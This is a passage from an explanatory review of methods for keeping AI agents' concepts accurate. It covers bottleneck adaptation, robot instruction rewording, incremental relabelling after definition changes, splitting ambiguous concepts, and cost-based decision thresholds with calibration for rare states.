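The new images have no labels, so the method predicts them with two other classifiers built on the same pretrained model and uses the more confident prediction. Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of bottleneck on five datasets. Adaptation raised average accuracy in the 12 combinations where at least one of the two classifiers was more accurate than the bottleneck was before adaptation, and lowered it in the three where neither was. On noisy photographs of everyday objects, for example, the better of the two classifiers was right 84.1%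 of the time, and adaptation lowered the best bottleneck's accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1%.

The method therefore moves a bottleneck towards the outputs of a general model. This is useful after a change of lighting, but it could erase a person's own definition of a concept. For example, the volunteer who excluded posters from "stop sign" might find them included again. Choi and colleagues could not have detected such a loss because they measured only the final answers, not the concepts. They also tested the method on the same images it had just adapted to, and their main results do not show how it performs when the original conditions return.

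### Changing how a robot reads its instructions

Robots can complete a task when given the instruction used in training but fail when someone rephrases it. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, first looked for the cause in a model called VLA-Adapter. They ran the model on a reworded instruction but replaced one set of its internal values with those it computed for the original wording. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. The robot's action network could evidently do the task, but small differences caused by the new wording made it fail.

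Their repair uses a separate language model, T5, which reads the instruction without seeing the scene. The robot's own language input receives the fixed sentence "perform the task", and the researchers retrain the action network from scratch on the original demonstrations, none of which include a reworded instruction. For π0.5, whose own language input already handled rewording well, they keep the real instruction in that input and add T5 alongside it.

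| Model | Reworded instructions, before → after | Original instructions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 46.8% → 70.9% | 98.2% → 98.0% |
| SmolVLA | 4.5% → 49.1% | 72.0% → 78.0% |
| π0.5 | 73.6% → 75.6% | 93.0% → 91.0% |

Training π0.5 for twice as long raised its success on the original instructions to 96.0%. In a small trial with a physical robot, the repaired VLA-Adapter succeeded on 50% of original instructions and 40% of reworded ones, while the unrepaired model failed every time.

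Adding T5 to VLA-Adapter without removing the old input barely helped, with 47.3% success on reworded instructions. T5 was a better source of meaning, but the agent's actions still mostly followed the old input. When the researchers gave the two inputs conflicting instructions, success fell to 5.1% if the old input was wrong, but only to 44.0% if T5's was wrong.

This repair ties different wordings to the same action, but it may not tie a word to the right object. The tests changed the instruction and left every object where it had been in training. If a robot goes to the butter's old place when asked for butter, then after this repair it might go there just as reliably when asked for "the block of butter". To find out, Yin and Zhang would have had to move the objects, as Zhang and colleagues did.

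### Relabelling after a definition changes

If the user has changed their mind, some of the old labels may now be wrong. Relabelling everything is safe but slow, and most of them may still be right. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a way to find the labels that a new definition could affect.

Suppose the household robot's written definition of a storage area was "contains boxes", and the user changes it to "contains boxes and has no bed". A room without boxes fails both definitions, so the labels of the 900 photographs without boxes, out of the 1,000 in the earlier example, cannot change. The system has to check only the other 100, and of these only the bedroom on moving day changes from yes to no. The emptied storeroom is still wrongly labeled no, because the new definition also requires boxes.

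The general method records which conditions decided each old label. A change in one condition has no effect beyond an "and" with another condition that is still false, or an "or" with another that is still true. If such conditions block every path from the changed conditions to the final answer, the old label stands. The system relabels the other records where the definition settles the label and asks a person about the rest. It then updates the classifier, using a sample of the unaffected records to preserve its earlier classifications.

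Lamaakal tested this on financial transactions, census records, network traffic and citations between papers. On average, the system reprocessed 14.7% of the records and found 94.6% of those whose labels had changed. Its F1 score, averaged over classes, was 90.2%, compared with 90.7% after relabelling everything and 78.9% with no update. An update took 179 seconds instead of 993. The system also keeps earlier versions, which suits a user who goes back to an old definition. When a definition returned after two revisions, accuracy was 90.6%, close to its original 91.5%.

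Two of the results are hard to reconcile with the method as described. If the rule for keeping old labels is sound, the system should find every changed label, but it found only 94.6% of them. The paper also reports that choosing 14.7% of the records at random found 71.1% of the changed labels, when a random choice should find about 14.7%. The time savings look believable, but the comparison with other ways of choosing records does not.

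The method also needs an explicit definition, which a classifier trained on yes-or-no answers doesn't have. A user could write one with a system such as Agile Deliberation.

### When one word covers two concepts

All these repairs assume that the right verdicts exist and that one concept can express them. But a rare state sometimes shows that the user was using one word for two concepts. For example, the user might tell the robot not to drive through storage areas, because it might knock things over, and also to leave parcels in the storage area.

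| Room | May the robot drive through? | Should it leave parcels there? |
|---|---|---|
| Full storeroom | No | Yes |
| Emptied storeroom | Yes | Yes |
| Bedroom on moving day | No | No |
| Ordinary bedroom | Yes | No |

In the full storeroom and the ordinary bedroom, one concept is enough for both instructions. In the other two rooms, the right classification for one instruction is wrong for the other. If the bedroom on moving day counts as a storage area, the robot will leave parcels in it; if it doesn't, the robot may drive into the boxes. Moving the boundary of "storage area" only exchanges one mistake for the other. Using two words, such as "storeroom" and "cluttered room", gives the right action in all four rooms.

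The user's labels can indicate which repair is needed. If the labels for a room depend on the task, the user probably has two concepts in mind. If they change without such a pattern, the user is more likely to be unsure and would find a second word just as hard to apply. Structured labelling can help because a user who has already grouped the cluttered bedrooms can name that group and choose separate rules for it.

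Adding a new word has drawbacks. The word needs its own labels, and someone has to decide which of the two words the person meant in each old instruction. The new word can also be too narrow. In the cartoon-robot experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues, six concepts for particular kinds of foot worked worse on new feet than one general concept did.

There is little direct evidence about when to add a word. The closest comes from Choi and colleagues, whose method adds concepts when the existing list is incomplete. It chooses the new concepts to improve the final answers and to differ from the old ones. But the new concepts come from the data, so they may not match any distinction a user would make.

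### Acting on the doubt that remains

Until a repair is complete, the agent needs a rule for acting under doubt. Let p be the probability that the concept applies in the state ahead. For an agent that has to avoid the concept, a false alarm means a needless detour, with cost F, and a miss means entering a forbidden place, with cost M. Treating the concept as present has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and treating it as absent has an expected cost of pM. Treating it as present is therefore cheaper when

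p > F / (F + M).

If the penalty is 1 for a detour and 20 for entering a storage area, the robot should stay out of any room that has more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being a storage area. It should therefore stay out even if it is 95% sure that the room is not one.

If the robot can ask the user, it should ask whenever the loss from asking is smaller than both expected losses. If each question carries a loss of 0.2, the robot would enter without asking when p is below 0.01, ask when p is between 0.01 and 0.8, and stay out without asking when p is higher.

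The rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that the concept applies in about 5% of the states rated 5%, and likewise for other ratings. Some calibration errors are easy to correct. PRESCA's outputs are probably too high because storage states are over-represented in its labels, but the designer can compensate by raising the threshold. In the earlier example with two storage cells out of 49, the threshold would rise from 0.048 to 0.37.

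Rare states are harder, because a classifier can be calibrated on average and badly wrong about one kind of state. Suppose it rates 1,000 states from the labelling distribution at 2%, and 20 of them are storage areas. The rating is exactly right for the group. Entering all 1,000 would incur a total penalty of 400 (20 storage areas at 20 each), while avoiding them all would incur 980, so the robot is correct to follow the rule and enter. But if all 20 are dark storerooms, the true probability for a dark storeroom is 100%. Suppose the robot then encounters 1,000 states rated 2% during its task, and half are dark storerooms. Entering them all incurs a penalty of 10,000, while staying out would have incurred 500.

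To reveal this error, the designer needs many labels from dark rooms. If the user looked at randomly chosen dark rooms and answered no every time, the designer would need 62 answers to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 21 dark rooms are storage areas. Until the designer has those labels, a cautious robot would stay out of dark rooms or ask about each one, regardless of its classifier's rating.

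In a state where the user has no verdict, p has no true value for the classifier to estimate. The robot can instead use the probability that the user would object to finding it there, and the same costs apply. For a bedroom full of crockery, that probability may be high even if the user never decides whether to call the room a storage area.
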